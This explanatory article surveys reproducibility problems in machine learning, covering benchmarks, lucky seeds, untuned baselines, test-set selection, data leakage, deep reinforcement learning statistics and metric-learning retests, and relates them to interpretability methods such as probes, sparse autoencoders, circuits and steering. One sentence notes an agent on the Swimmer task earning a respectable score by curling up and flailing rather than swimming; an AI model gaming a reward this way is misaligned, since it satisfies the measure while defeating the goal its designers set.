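# Machine learning's reproducibility problems and what they suggest about interpretability research

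## What reproducibility means in machine learning, and why interpretability is compared with it

Reproducibility is the extent to which other people can repeat a study and get the same result. Researchers have worried about it since the late 2010s in machine learning, the branch of computer science in which programs learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules. Those who repeated published experiments often found that a reported improvement shrank, and sometimes that it disappeared. Interpretability is a younger, related field that studies what goes on inside trained neural networks, the kind of program behind today's chatbots and image classifiers. Its researchers have started to test their own findings in similar ways. Whether machine learning's record is a good guide to the results depends on what researchers in each field claim and how they check it.

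### How a machine learning paper makes its case

Most machine learning papers introduce a method, such as a new network design or training procedure, and support it by comparing its performance with that of other methods. Gundersen, Kirkpatrick and Coakley (2023), in *Sources of Irreproducibility in Machine Learning*, call the standard experiment a model comparison, in which several models learn from the same data under the same conditions and the experimenters see which performs best on an agreed measure.

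The competition usually takes place on a benchmark. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, break a benchmark into four parts: a learning problem, a standard dataset split into a training set and a test set, a measure of performance, and a public leaderboard. Their example is MNIST, a set of small grey images of handwritten digits. The problem is to name the digit, and the measure is accuracy (the share of test images the model names correctly). Current methods reach about 99.87%, so researchers regard MNIST as solved. The format goes back to DARPA, the American defence research agency, which adopted it in the late 1980s after years of grand promises from the researchers it funded. DARPA gave contestants the training data and judged their programs on data the contestants had not seen.

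The authors then print a table of scores, with a row for their method and a row for each baseline, an existing or simple method that the new one has to beat. If the new method's score is the best so far, they call it the state of the art. Oh (2026), in *Position*, found that at major conferences, frequently more than 30% of accepted papers use the phrase in their abstracts.

The score is an average. For a test set of n items, Freiesleben and Zezulka write the error of a model f as

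R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where xᵢ is an input, yᵢ the right answer, and ℓ the penalty for a mismatch (say 0 if the model is right and 1 if it is wrong). Nobody cares much about those n items for their own sake. Researchers want the expected error, the average penalty over all the inputs that the same source could produce, and R̂ is a good estimate of it if the test data are independent of the model, if they are independent draws from a single distribution, and if there are enough of them.

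Even a sound estimate supports a weaker claim than the usual wording suggests. Oh compared the top 20 models in pairs on each of ten public leaderboards. He tested whether the average gap was more than a fifth of the standard deviation of the gap from task to task, whether the winner won on more than 60% of tasks, and whether the ranking survived when a fifth of the tasks were dropped. More than half of the comparisons failed at least one test. Counting a failure on any one test raises the rate, but on the language benchmark that Oh studied most closely, it stayed above 30% whichever single threshold he varied, and failures were most common among the top ten models, where claims of a new state of the art concentrate. According to a review of conference papers, *NIPS* (2018), 91% gave no score for an uninformed guess, so a reader could not rule out that every method in the table was worse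 than guessing.

### Rerun, reproduction and replication

A rerun repeats an experiment with the same code and settings, usually with different random seeds. A random seed is a number that fixes the chance elements of a run, such as the network's starting weights and the order of the training examples. In a reproduction, an independent group obtains the reported result with the authors' code and data. In a replication, an independent group obtains it with its own code, or on new data or models.

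These checks differ in which mistakes they can catch. Semmelrock, Ross-Hellauer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* that running the same code on the same data will probably give the same number, even if the code or data contains mistakes. Writing new code and using different data is harder, but agreement is then stronger evidence for the result.

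The older literature uses "replicable" and "reproducible" inconsistently. At a workshop on reproducible research in July 2011, two speakers in a row gave the terms opposite definitions, according to an account quoted in *Terminologies for Reproducible Research* (2018). Plesser (2018), in *Reproducibility vs. Replicability*, traced the confusion to two traditions. The geophysicist Jon Claerbout, one of the first computational scientists to take up reproducibility, used "reproducing" for running the same software on the same data. Experimental scientists had long used "reproducibility" for agreement between different laboratories and instruments, and the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional body in computing, followed them in its 2016 definitions. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) announced that it had swapped the two definitions on the advice of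 an American standards organisation.

| Term | What happens | ACM's word until May 2020 | ACM's word since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun | Same code and settings, usually new seeds | Repeatability (if the same team does it) | Repeatability (if the same team does it) |
| Reproduction | Independent group, authors' code and data | Replicability | Reproducibility |
| Replication | Independent group, own code, or new data or models | Reproducibility | Replicability |

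A 2018 paper that follows ACM and reports a "replicability" study used the original authors' code, while a 2023 paper with the same word did not. The date alone does not settle the meaning, because 2018 papers that followed Claerbout already used the words in today's sense. Said and Bellogín (2026), in *Reproducibility in Recommender Systems*, describe a conference track that opened in 2020 with the old meanings and reversed them in its 2022 call for papers. Mathematicians had to adjust too. *Stability is Stable* (2023) uses "replicability" for a formal property of learning algorithms that was first called "reproducibility". An algorithm has this property if two runs with the same randomness on different samples give the same answer with high probability. ACM's archived page for the superseded version of *Artifact Review and Badging* defines reproducibility by the use of the author's artifacts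 (the code and data that come with a paper), but further down it assigns the badge "Results Reproduced" to work done without them.

Researchers have no agreed standard for how closely results must match to count as reproduced. Exact matches are rare. *A Systematic Review of Reproducibility Research in Natural Language Processing* (Belz, Shimorina and colleagues, 2021) collected 513 scores from language-processing papers that researchers had tried to reproduce under the same conditions, and only 77 came out identical. When four groups repeated one study of automatic language-proficiency scoring, all found similarly large deviations from the original results, but only one concluded that the reproduction had failed. Gundersen and colleagues address this by distinguishing three levels of agreement. Two experiments can agree in their outcome (the model gives the same answer to every test item),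 in their analysis (the answers differ, but the same calculation still puts the same method ahead), or only in their interpretation (a different calculation still supports the same conclusion).

### Four ways a gain can be false

In a hypothetical example, a team proposes a method called Nova that classifies product reviews as favourable or not. On a benchmark of 1,000 test reviews, the team reports 86% accuracy for Nova and 84% for the baseline. It claims a gain of two percentage points, but Nova is actually no better than the baseline.

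Lucky seeds could produce that table. Suppose the team trains Nova with five seeds and gets 83, 84, 84, 83 and 86, then trains the baseline with five and gets 84, 82, 86, 85 and 83. Both average 84, but if the team prints Nova's best run beside the baseline's first, the table reads 86 against 84. A team that runs each method once can get the same pair by accident. Semmelrock and colleagues list reporting only the best run among the common faults in the literature. The effect of chance varies with the model. In an extreme case from Pham and colleagues, described by Gundersen and colleagues, 16 identical training runs of one network ended with test accuracies from 9% to 99%. Deep reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, became the best-known problem area. Rerunning both methods with new seeds exposes the fault, but fixing the seed doesn't, because the lucky run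 then comes out the same every time.

An untuned baseline can also make a new method look better than it is, and rerunning the experiment doesn't reveal the problem. Most methods have hyperparameters, settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate (how far the network adjusts after each batch of examples). Tuning is the search for good values. Suppose the team tries 40 combinations for Nova but runs the baseline at settings copied from an older paper. Nova reaches 86 and the baseline 84, though the same 40 trials would have raised the baseline to 86 as well. The gap will reappear with new seeds and in a reproduction that uses the team's own code, which contains the bad settings. Only a group that tunes both methods equally will see it close. *A Worrying Reproducibility Study of Intent-Aware Recommendation Models* (Shehzad, Ferrari Dacrema and Jannach, 2025) found a real instance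 in a paper on product recommendation. To make the comparison fair, that paper fixed the embedding size, the length of the list of numbers that represents each user or product, at 64 for every model. But the embedding size is itself a hyperparameter, and 64 may suit one model and work very badly for another.

Choosing a model by its test score tends to inflate the published result. Suppose the team builds 15 variants of Nova, each with a true accuracy of 84%, scores them all on the 1,000 test reviews, and publishes the best. Chance gives each score a standard deviation of about 1.2 points (√(0.84 × 0.16 / 1000)). The highest of 15 such scores is on average about 1.7 standard deviations above the true accuracy, so the published score is around 86%. The inflation is smaller if the variants make the same mistakes, as related models tend to. Bell and Kampman (2021), in *Perspectives on Machine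 Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis*, liken the practice to inventing a hypothesis after seeing the results, a fault psychologists know well. To avoid the inflation, teams usually make their choices on a separate validation set and then use the test set once. Freiesleben and Zezulka add that some dependence between model and test data does not always ruin the estimate, though it can widen the margin of error considerably. Rerunning the published variant on the same 1,000 reviews can repeat the inflated score, but on new reviews it would score about 84% on average.

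Data leakage means that information from the test data reaches the model during training. For example, Nova's training set might include reviews collected from the web, with 200 of the 1,000 test reviews among them. If Nova gets 94% of those right because it was trained on them, and 84% of the other 800, its overall score is 86%. Duplicates of this kind do occur in real datasets. Shehzad and colleagues found leakage between the training and test portions of a music-listening dataset for 17,290 of its 23,566 users. Other leaks are harder to spot. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers, warns that if the rows of a dataset cluster by patient or device, a random split puts near-copies on both sides, and it recommends splitting by patient instead. Semmelrock and colleagues give the example of predicting high blood pressure from a patient's use of blood-pressure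 drugs, which patients take because a doctor has already made the diagnosis. They also count using test data to pick a model's input features as leakage, so leakage overlaps with test-set feedback. Anyone who reproduces Nova with the team's own data will also reproduce the leak.

### What interpretability researchers claim

Developers design a neural network's training process but not the abilities that result, and they mostly do not know how the network produces those abilities. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to find out. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on unfamiliar inputs, or to reach some other practical goal. In the paper's account, researchers can either take the network apart, guess what each part does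 and test the guess, or start from a human concept and look for the part that corresponds to it. In one success, researchers studied a small network that had learned to add numbers that wrap around, as hours do on a clock face, and found that it used a Fourier transform, a technique for breaking signals into waves, where a person would carry digits.

Nearly all the methods work on activations, the numbers that a network computes at each layer while it processes an input. In probing, researchers record the activations for many sentences and train a small classifier to predict a property of each sentence from them, such as whether it is in the past tense. If the classifier succeeds on sentences it wasn't trained on, they conclude that the activations carry information about tense. This is a modest claim, because the network might never use that information. Sharkey and colleagues stress that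 probes detect correlations rather than causes.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) address the problem that single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to understand a network neuron by neuron. An SAE is a small extra network that learns to approximate an activation vector x as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. In its common form, it computes f = ReLU(Wx + b), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and reconstructs the vector as x̂ = Df + c. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|fⱼ|. The first term penalises reconstruction error, the second encourages the SAE to use few entries, and λ sets the balance between them. Researchers call the entries features. They, or a language model, read the texts that activate a feature most strongly and give it a label, such as "legal language". The claim is then that the network represents this concept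 by this feature. Training does not test that claim, because the objective measures only how accurate the reconstruction is and how few entries it uses.

A circuit is a subset of a network's components that researchers think produces a particular behaviour. They often find circuits by patching activations. For example, they give a language model two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", and store the activations from the first. Then they run the second prompt again, replacing one component's activation with the stored one, and measure how far the answer moves from Rome towards Paris. They repeat this for other components and keep those that shift the answer. The result is a fairly detailed causal claim that these components, working together in a particular way, produce the behaviour.

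Steering is the most practical of these methods. Researchers change a model's output by altering its activations, for example by taking the average difference between activations on polite and rude texts and adding it while the model writes. If the text becomes more polite, they have shown that the change has that effect. This isn't enough to establish that they have found the model's own representation of politeness, though they often claim to have done so. Changing the activations in many other directions might also make the text blander and so more polite.

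All of this work involves numbers, such as the accuracy of a probe or the share of a behaviour that a circuit accounts for, but they serve as evidence for a claim about how the network works, and that claim is what readers take away. In Nova's case the claim and the score were almost the same thing, so the claim disappears if the two points do. An interpretability result can keep its numbers through a rerun and a reproduction, and the explanation based on them can still be wrong. In the terms of Gundersen and colleagues, the outcome and analysis would agree, and the problem would be in the interpretation, which may have been wrong in the original study.

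### Machine learning as the reference class

A reference class is a group of past cases that a forecaster uses to estimate how a new case will turn out. Someone estimating the cost of a bridge can add up the steel and the wages, or can use earlier bridges as a reference class and look at how far they overran their budgets. Choosing the class is difficult because every case belongs to many groups. The bridge, for example, is also a government contract and a job for one particular firm.

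Interpretability could be compared with more than one field to assess how reliable its findings are. Based on subject matter, it could also be compared with psychology or neuroscience. Bell and Kampman looked to psychology for lessons about machine learning because both fields study complex systems with surprising behaviour, though they cautioned that machine learning is fundamentally an applied discipline and psychology is not.

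The argument for machine learning as the nearest class rests on shared institutions instead. Many interpretability researchers trained in machine learning. They submit to the same conferences as other machine learning researchers, use the same software for their experiments, and are reviewed by the same pool of people. Sharkey and colleagues are a fair sample of this overlap. The 29 of them include staff of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which build large models, as well as university researchers and people at small research organisations. If habits such as reporting the best run or neglecting the baseline come from how a community trains its members, publishes their work and rewards them, interpretability has probably inherited those habits, but it may have inherited fewer if they come from competition for higher scores.

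## Rerunning the same algorithm: deep reinforcement learning and random seeds

Deep reinforcement learning is the best-known field where rerunning the same algorithm can give different results. In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. At each step it observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. It has to find a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that earns as much total reward as possible. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network supplies the policy or estimates how much reward each action will bring.

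Researchers mostly test these algorithms on video games and simulated robots. Many use HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner that earns reward for moving forward, or Atari games such as Breakout, in which the agent bounces a ball off a paddle into rows of bricks. They report the average return over many attempts, where the return is the total reward from one attempt.

### Why identical runs drift apart

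A reinforcement learning agent collects its own training data by acting, whereas a program that learns to classify images gets the same images on every run, perhaps in a different order. If the agent happens to move left early in one run and right in another, it sees different situations, learns different things from them, and then acts differently again. Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call this the cascading effect.

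They measured the effect of each source of chance on Breakout with deep Q-learning, an algorithm that trains a network to predict the reward that will follow each action. First they wrote a version in which they controlled every source of chance, and five training runs gave identical scores throughout. Then they let in one source at a time, with five runs of 20 million steps for each. When only the network's starting weights differed, the standard deviation of the final scores was 44% of their average. Random behaviour in the game gave 38%, and different exploratory moves gave 17%. The graphics processor's arithmetic, which can vary very slightly from run to run, gave 12%, although it took tens of thousands of steps before these differences led an agent to choose a different action.

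Five runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, and this was one algorithm on one game, so the ranking of the sources of variation is uncertain. Nagarajan and colleagues could not show that starting weights mattered more than exploratory moves. It is clearer that small differences grew, because in every group the runs began close together and spread out during training. Fixing the seeds also does not guarantee identical results, since the fully controlled program gave different learning curves on two machines with different hardware and software.

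A trained agent's scores also vary from game to game. Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019), in *Let's Play Again*, trained agents with three algorithms on five Atari games, using ten seeds for each combination, then had every agent play 100 games. On Q*bert, the scores of agents trained with the A2C algorithm fell into two clusters, and the average, 2,425, lay between them, where few games ended. Playing more games with a trained agent takes little compute, so researchers can easily measure this variation. But picking the seed with the best score tends to select an agent whose scores vary a lot, which makes the usual inflation of results worse.

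### What Henderson and colleagues tested

*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* by Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) made the problem widely known. They studied four algorithms that researchers often used as baselines. Two of them, Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO) and Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), improve the policy in small steps. TRPO strictly limits how far one update can change the agent's choices, and PPO replaces the limit with a simpler penalty or cut-off. The other two, Deep Deterministic Policy Gradients (DDPG) and ACKTR, also train a network to estimate how good each action is. Henderson and colleagues tested all four on simulated bodies, mainly HalfCheetah and Hopper, a less stable body whose attempt ends early if it fails. In most experiments they ran each setting five times, always with the same five seeds, and changed one thing at a time.

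Network size alone could determine whether an algorithm worked. With two layers of 64 units, PPO's average return was 2,790 on Hopper and 2,201 on HalfCheetah. With layers of 400 and 300 units, it was 61 and −1,180. The same change barely affected TRPO on Hopper. The papers that Henderson and colleagues reviewed used several network sizes. Some papers also multiplied all rewards by a constant such as 0.1 before training. Henderson and colleagues found that DDPG failed to learn on HalfCheetah when this constant was below 0.01.

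The choice of task also mattered. TRPO came last of the four algorithms on HalfCheetah but first on Hopper, Walker2d and Swimmer. DDPG came first on HalfCheetah and last on the other three, so a paper that showed only HalfCheetah could have presented it as the best of the four. On Swimmer, an agent can earn a return of about 130 by curling up and flailing without properly swimming, so a respectable score can come from unwanted behaviour.

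Large gaps between average returns could often be due to chance. On Walker2d, ACKTR's average return was 44% higher than DDPG's, but the 95% interval for the difference ran from −81% to +112%. Most of the earlier papers that Henderson and colleagues surveyed had used five runs or fewer, and two had averaged only their best few runs.

### Ten identical runs, split in two

Henderson and colleagues trained TRPO on HalfCheetah ten times with identical settings, changing only the random seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and plotted each group's average return over the course of training. The two curves lay far apart, and a t-test, which compares two averages relative to the spread of the scores, gave p = 0.0016. Taken at face value, this means that if there were no real difference between the groups, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about once in 600 tries. There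 was in fact no real difference, because both groups ran the same program.

The figure is hard to take at face value. Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways. If the runs differ only in their seeds, each split is equally likely, so the most lopsided one, the best five against the worst five, has a 1 in 126 chance of occurring. A test that counts splits therefore can't give a p-value below 1/126, or about 0.008. A t-test can go lower because it assumes that the scores follow a bell curve, but it still gives about 0.003 when ten typical scores from a bell curve are sorted into the best five and the worst five.

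The calculation is also unclear. Henderson and colleagues describe it as an "average 2-sample t-test across entire training distribution" and report t = −9.09 beside the p-value. With five runs a side, a single t-test with that t would give a p-value of about 0.00002, so the two numbers are probably separate averages over many points in training. Those points are not independent, because a run that is ahead after a million steps will usually still be ahead a little later. Testing every point along the curve therefore mostly repeats one comparison. If the test treated the points as separate observations, the p-value would be far too small.

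It also matters whether they chose the split in advance. They write in the supplement that they divided the runs at random, but not that they fixed the division before seeing the results or tried only one. They made the comparison with both TRPO and DDPG on two bodies and put one of the four cases in the main text. With four comparisons of identical programs, the chance that at least one reaches p < 0.05 is about 19%, even if every test is sound.

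The demonstration still shows that averages over five runs can differ a great deal just because of the seeds. But Henderson and colleagues were wrong to conclude that seeds alone can create "statistically different distributions", because two samples from the same program come from the same distribution. The demonstration is also a single example, so it doesn't show how often such large differences occur.

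Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, estimated the false positive rate. They first compared two unnamed algorithms on HalfCheetah, with five runs each. Welch's t-test, which allows the two algorithms to have different spreads, gave p = 0.031. They then revealed that both were the same DDPG code. They used one number per run, the average return at the end of training, which avoided the problem of dependent points.

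They then took 42 runs of one algorithm, repeatedly drew two random groups from them, and counted how often a test wrongly found a difference between the groups. With five runs in each group, Welch's test did so slightly more than 5% of the time, close to its intended rate. Another common test, the bootstrap, did so about 10% of the time. The risk of a false alarm is greater when researchers skip testing, or run many tests and report the one that worked. Colas and colleagues also advised against the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which Henderson and colleagues had used, because it can detect that two sets of scores differ but not which is higher.

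### How many runs a comparison needs

False alarms are one kind of error, and the other is missing a real difference. The chance of detecting a difference that exists is a test's power, and researchers usually aim for 80%. The standard formula for the number of runs per algorithm is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ/Δ)²

where Δ is the true difference between the two averages and σ is the standard deviation from run to run. The formula follows from the error in a measured gap. With n runs each, that error has a standard deviation of σ√(2/n). For a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test accepts only gaps larger than 1.96 times this amount. If the true gap were exactly at the limit, the measured gap would fall short of it half the time. For the measured gap to clear the limit 80% of the time, the true gap has to be another 0.84 times the error above it. Setting Δ = 2.8 × σ√(2/n) and solving for n gives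 the formula.

If the true difference is one standard deviation, n = 2 × 7.84 = 15.68, so each algorithm needs 16 runs. Detecting half that difference takes about four times as many. The table shows the number of runs the formula gives and the chance that an ordinary two-sided t-test detects the difference with only five runs per algorithm.

| True difference, in standard deviations | Runs per algorithm for 80% power (formula) | Chance of detecting it with five runs each |
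|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63 | about 11% |
| 1 | 16 | about 29% |
| 1.5 | 7 | about 55% |
| 2 | 4 | about 79% |

The formula underestimates the number of runs needed in the bottom rows because it treats σ as known. In practice researchers estimate σ from the same few runs, so where the formula gives four runs, even five fall just short of 80% power.

Low power also inflates the improvements that reach statistical significance. With five runs per algorithm, a t-test gives p < 0.05 only if the measured gap is at least 1.46 times the measured standard deviation. If the true difference is one standard deviation, most experiments will miss it, and those that detect it will usually overestimate it. A rerun with new seeds will tend to show a smaller improvement, even though the method is better and nobody has done anything wrong. So a smaller gap in a rerun is not in itself evidence that the original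 improvement was false.

Colas and colleagues compared two variants of DDPG on HalfCheetah that differ in how the agent explores. With five runs each, the averages were 3,523 and 4,905, a gap of 1,382, with standard deviations of 1,341 and 990. Welch's test gave p = 0.1. They calculated that five runs would miss a true gap of this size 51% of the time, and ten runs less than 20% of the time. They then ran ten of each and found a gap of 1,633, with p = 0.0037.

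Their power figures are for a one-sided test, which checks for a difference in only one direction. With a two-sided test, five runs would miss the gap nearly two-thirds of the time, and the formula above gives 12 runs instead of 10. Their numbers also depend on standard deviations estimated from five runs, and small samples tend to underestimate the standard deviation. In one of their examples, a researcher who underestimated it by 40% would choose 7 runs when 17 were needed. They recommend at least 20 runs in a pilot study, and then more runs than the calculation gives.

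A year later, the same team compared two newer algorithms, SAC and TD3, using 192 runs of each on HalfCheetah. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2019) reports that SAC was better by 0.93 standard deviations. The team estimated that 10 to 15 runs of each would be enough to detect this difference, while the formula gives 19. They also estimated that with five runs, the difference would have to be three to four times as large to be detected, which is a more pessimistic estimate than the table above gives. By all of these estimates, five runs can reliably detect only a very large difference.

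### Better statistics for a handful of runs

Sixteen runs are practical on one simulated robot but much less so on Atari, where researchers usually report results on dozens of games. Five runs on each of more than 50 games take over 1,000 days on a graphics processor. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) therefore looked for statistics that work with three to ten runs per game.

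Agarwal and colleagues used Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 games on which an agent gets only two to three hours of play per game. Researchers convert the scores to a common scale, on which 0 is random play and 1 is an average human player. They then average the runs for each game and report the median of the 26 averages. Agarwal and colleagues trained recent algorithms 100 times on every game and drew small groups of runs from this pool, to see what a paper with three, five or ten runs might have reported. The medians varied a great deal. Some were also biased, so that a median from five runs was on average too high or too low, by an amount that depended on the algorithm. A reliable median on this benchmark took 50 to 100 runs, more than the 20 or 30 that researchers in the field tended to think were enough.

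The interquartile mean replaces the median. With 26 games and ten runs each, researchers sort the 260 scores, drop the lowest 65 and the highest 65, and average the remaining 130. Suppose there are eight scores: 0, 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.9, 1.2 and 13. Their mean is 2, almost entirely because of the last one. The median is 0.4 and depends only on the two middle scores. The interquartile mean is (0.1 + 0.3 + 0.5 + 0.9)/4 = 0.45. One game with extremely high scores can't distort it, and because it averages half the scores, it varies less from one set of runs to another than the median does.

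A stratified bootstrap then gives an interval that shows how uncertain that number is. For each game separately, a computer draws ten runs at random from the ten available, with replacement, so it may pick some runs more than once and others not at all. It calculates the interquartile mean of the new set of 260 scores and repeats the process, typically 50,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. The bootstrap is called stratified because the computer draws within each game, so every game contributes ten scores each time.

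The recommendation relies on pooling scores over many games. Colas and colleagues had warned against using the bootstrap with fewer than 20 runs, a minimum they later raised to 50, but their warning concerned a single task, where five runs give only five scores. When Agarwal and colleagues checked their pooled intervals against a set of 200 runs, about ten runs per game were enough, but three gave intervals that were too narrow. For the average on a single game, they too found that 20 to 30 runs could be too few.

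The last of the main tools is the performance profile, a graph of all the scores at once. For M games with N runs each, it plots

F(τ) = (1/MN) × (the number of runs with a score above τ)

for every value of τ. At τ = 1, for instance, the height of the curve is the share of runs that beat the average human. If one algorithm's curve is higher everywhere, that algorithm is better by any reasonable summary. If the curves cross, one algorithm is ahead on easy targets and the other on hard ones, and the winner depends on the summary that the researchers choose.

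### Which rankings changed

In the published results on Atari 100k, an algorithm called OTR had a higher median score than one called DER. With 100 runs of each, DER appeared to be better. DER also overtook CURL, which had been reported as a clear improvement over it. The CURL paper had reported each agent's highest score from ten evaluations during training, whereas DER's published score came from the end of training. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER the same way as CURL, it did far better than CURL's published result. The reported advantage of another algorithm, SUNRISE, also came largely from taking a maximum, in its case over eight hyperparameter settings for each game.

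Random seeds did not cause all of these reversals. CURL and SUNRISE looked better because of how their authors chose the scores to report, and more runs of the same procedure would have given the same kind of advantage. Agarwal and colleagues also had to write their own code for DER and OTR because none was public, and they changed one of DER's settings to match newer algorithms, so that part of the study was a replication, not a rerun. Some of DER's recovery may come from the new code or the new setting.

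Other gains held up with enough runs. For example, the algorithm SPR did beat DER, although the difference was not statistically significant with 5 to 15 runs. Agarwal and colleagues use this case to warn against reading "not significant" as "no improvement", and they prefer confidence intervals to pass-or-fail tests for the same reason.

Agarwal and colleagues found similar problems on three other benchmarks, using individual runs obtained mostly from the original researchers. On a set of six simulated control tasks from DeepMind, most algorithms did not consistently rank above the ones they had reportedly beaten, and they concluded that many of the reported improvements were spurious. On Procgen, a set of 16 games, they estimated the probability that a newer algorithm would beat an older one on a randomly chosen game. In several cases where a paper had claimed an improvement, this probability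 was only 50% to 70%, and in one it was 40% to 50%. On the full Atari benchmark, the ranking of the algorithms depended on whether they used the median or the interquartile mean.

That last result is a limit of the tools, because researchers still have to choose a summary, and Agarwal and colleagues say that the best one is an open question. The standard intervals also cover only the chance differences between runs on the same games. When Agarwal and colleagues let the choice of games vary as well, the intervals became much wider. A narrow interval on 26 games is therefore weak evidence of how the algorithm would do on a 27th.

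### When the code is part of the method

Different implementations of the same algorithm can perform very differently. Henderson and colleagues compared three implementations of TRPO on HalfCheetah, all with the same small network. The original code from 2015 averaged a score of 1,939, the version in the popular library rllab averaged 834, and the version in OpenAI's Baselines averaged 205. The standard errors were 140, 317 and 256, respectively, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap between the first and the last. The Baselines version had the highest score of the three on Hopper, so it was not simply broken.

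The comparison mixes differences in code with differences in settings. The rllab version used a simpler linear model to estimate future reward, because the library offered no other option. In one plot comparing the three, Henderson and colleagues also gave two of the codebases more data per update, after finding that they performed better with it. A reader can't tell how much of the gap would remain if each version had its best settings. But researchers who used one of these libraries for a baseline faced the same mix of code and settings differences, and papers often left such details out.

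Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* that most of PPO's gain in reward over TRPO came from what they call code-level optimisations, which are additions that appear only in the code or that a paper mentions as minor details. These additions also changed how the algorithms behaved at a basic level. PPO's better scores were real, but researchers had credited them to the wrong cause. To find out whether PPO's new rule for limiting updates was an improvement, they would have needed to give TRPO the same additions.

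As with Nova's untuned baseline, a rerun can't reveal this kind of error. More seeds make the estimate of each algorithm's score more precise, and Agarwal and colleagues' intervals show how precise it is. They say their tools apply to performance after tuning, so the intervals don't reflect how much tuning each method received. In Henderson and colleagues' results, PPO averaged 2,201 on HalfCheetah. That is about 2,000 points more than the Baselines version of TRPO, but only 262 more than the original TRPO code, which is less than PPO's standard error of 323. A hundred runs of PPO and the Baselines TRPO could give a narrow interval around the lead, but its size would still depend on which version of TRPO the experimenters had picked.

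## Retesting published methods against tuned baselines: metric learning and recommender systems

A new method may outperform an old one only because it was tuned more, so a fair comparison has to tune both. Several teams have retested whole lines of research this way, rerunning published methods with the same architecture (the layout of the network), the same data and the same number of tuning trials for each. AxBench, a benchmark for methods of steering language models, later applied a similar design to interpretability. The best-known retests are in metric learning and recommender systems, where papers had reported steady progress for years.

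A retest with tuned baselines can expose a baseline that was left untuned in the original paper, whereas rerunning the original experiment repeats the problem. But the retesters choose the setup for every method, so a new method can lose because it was set up badly, just as the baselines were in the original papers.

### Two old losses and their successors

In metric learning, a network learns to measure how similar two things are, usually images. It turns each image into an embedding, a list of perhaps 128 numbers treated as a point in space. Training moves the points so that similar images end up close together, and an image search can then return the images nearest to a user's photo. Researchers test the network on classes that were not in its training data. CUB200, for example, has photos of 200 kinds of bird, and the network trains on 100 of them and is tested on the other 100. Cars196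 and Stanford Online Products (SOP) also hold out classes for testing. The classes are car models in Cars196 and more than 22,000 individual products in SOP. The usual score, called Recall@1 or Precision@1, is the share of test images whose nearest neighbour belongs to the same class.

Most papers in the field proposed a new loss, the quantity that training tries to make small. According to Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020), in *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, two older losses are the foundation for many of them. The contrastive loss, from 2006, works on pairs of images:

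L = [d_p − m_pos]₊ + [m_neg − d_n]₊

Here d_p is the distance between two images of the same class, d_n is the distance between two images of different classes, and [x]₊ is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The loss reaches zero once the same-class pair is closer than m_pos and the different-class pair is further apart than m_neg. The same thresholds apply to every pair, although two photos of one species may differ far more than two photos of another.

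In theory, the triplet loss allows for this. It takes an anchor image, a positive (another image of the same class) and a negative (an image of a different class), and compares the two distances from the anchor:

L = [d_ap − d_an + m]₊

The loss depends only on the difference between the anchor's distances to its positive and its negative. With a margin m of 0.1, an anchor 0.6 from its positive and 0.65 from its negative gives a loss of 0.05, and the loss is zero once the negative is at least 0.7 away. Some later losses compare many pairs at once. Others, such as CosFace (2018) and ArcFace (2019), come from face recognition and train the network as a classifier that has to get each image right by a set margin.

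### Where the reported gains came from

Many papers reported that newer losses achieved more than double the accuracy of the contrastive loss and nearly 50% more than the triplet loss. Musgrave and colleagues examined the papers, and the code that came with some of them, and found several reasons to doubt these figures.

Metric learning researchers take a network already trained to classify the photos in ImageNet, a large labelled collection, and train it further, so a better starting network raises the score whatever loss function they use. Before further training, the GoogleNet network scored 41.1% on CUB200 and 33.9% on Cars196, while ResNet50 scored 48.7% and 43.5%. A widely cited 2017 paper used ResNet50 for its own method and claimed huge gains over rivals that had used GoogleNet.

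Other differences appeared only in the code. Most authors described a simple way of cropping the training images, but the code for some recent papers used a more elaborate method, which helps a network generalise. In the code for one 2019 paper, the authors froze some of the starting network's parameters and noted that this added two points on CUB200, but they left this out of the paper.

Most papers also had no validation set. The researchers trained on half the classes, checked the network on the test classes at regular intervals, and reported its best score. This has the same effect as publishing the best of Nova's 15 variants, because each check is another chance to get a high score by luck.

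Some of the old losses' very low scores also seem to go back to a single 2016 paper, which introduced a competing loss called the lifted structure loss. From a batch of N images, that paper's code picked only N/2 pairs for the contrastive loss and N/3 triplets for the triplet loss. A batch of 32 images with four from each of eight classes contains 496 pairs and 2,688 triplets, so the code would have used only about 16 and 10 of them. The code also set the triplet margin to 1, though the best value tends to be around 0.1. Embeddings in this field usually have length 1, so no two can be more than 2 apart. A margin of 1 then requires an image to be farther from an image of another class than from one of its own class by at least half that maximum.

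Most later authors cited these numbers instead of running the old losses themselves, so their papers included no baseline code for others to rerun.

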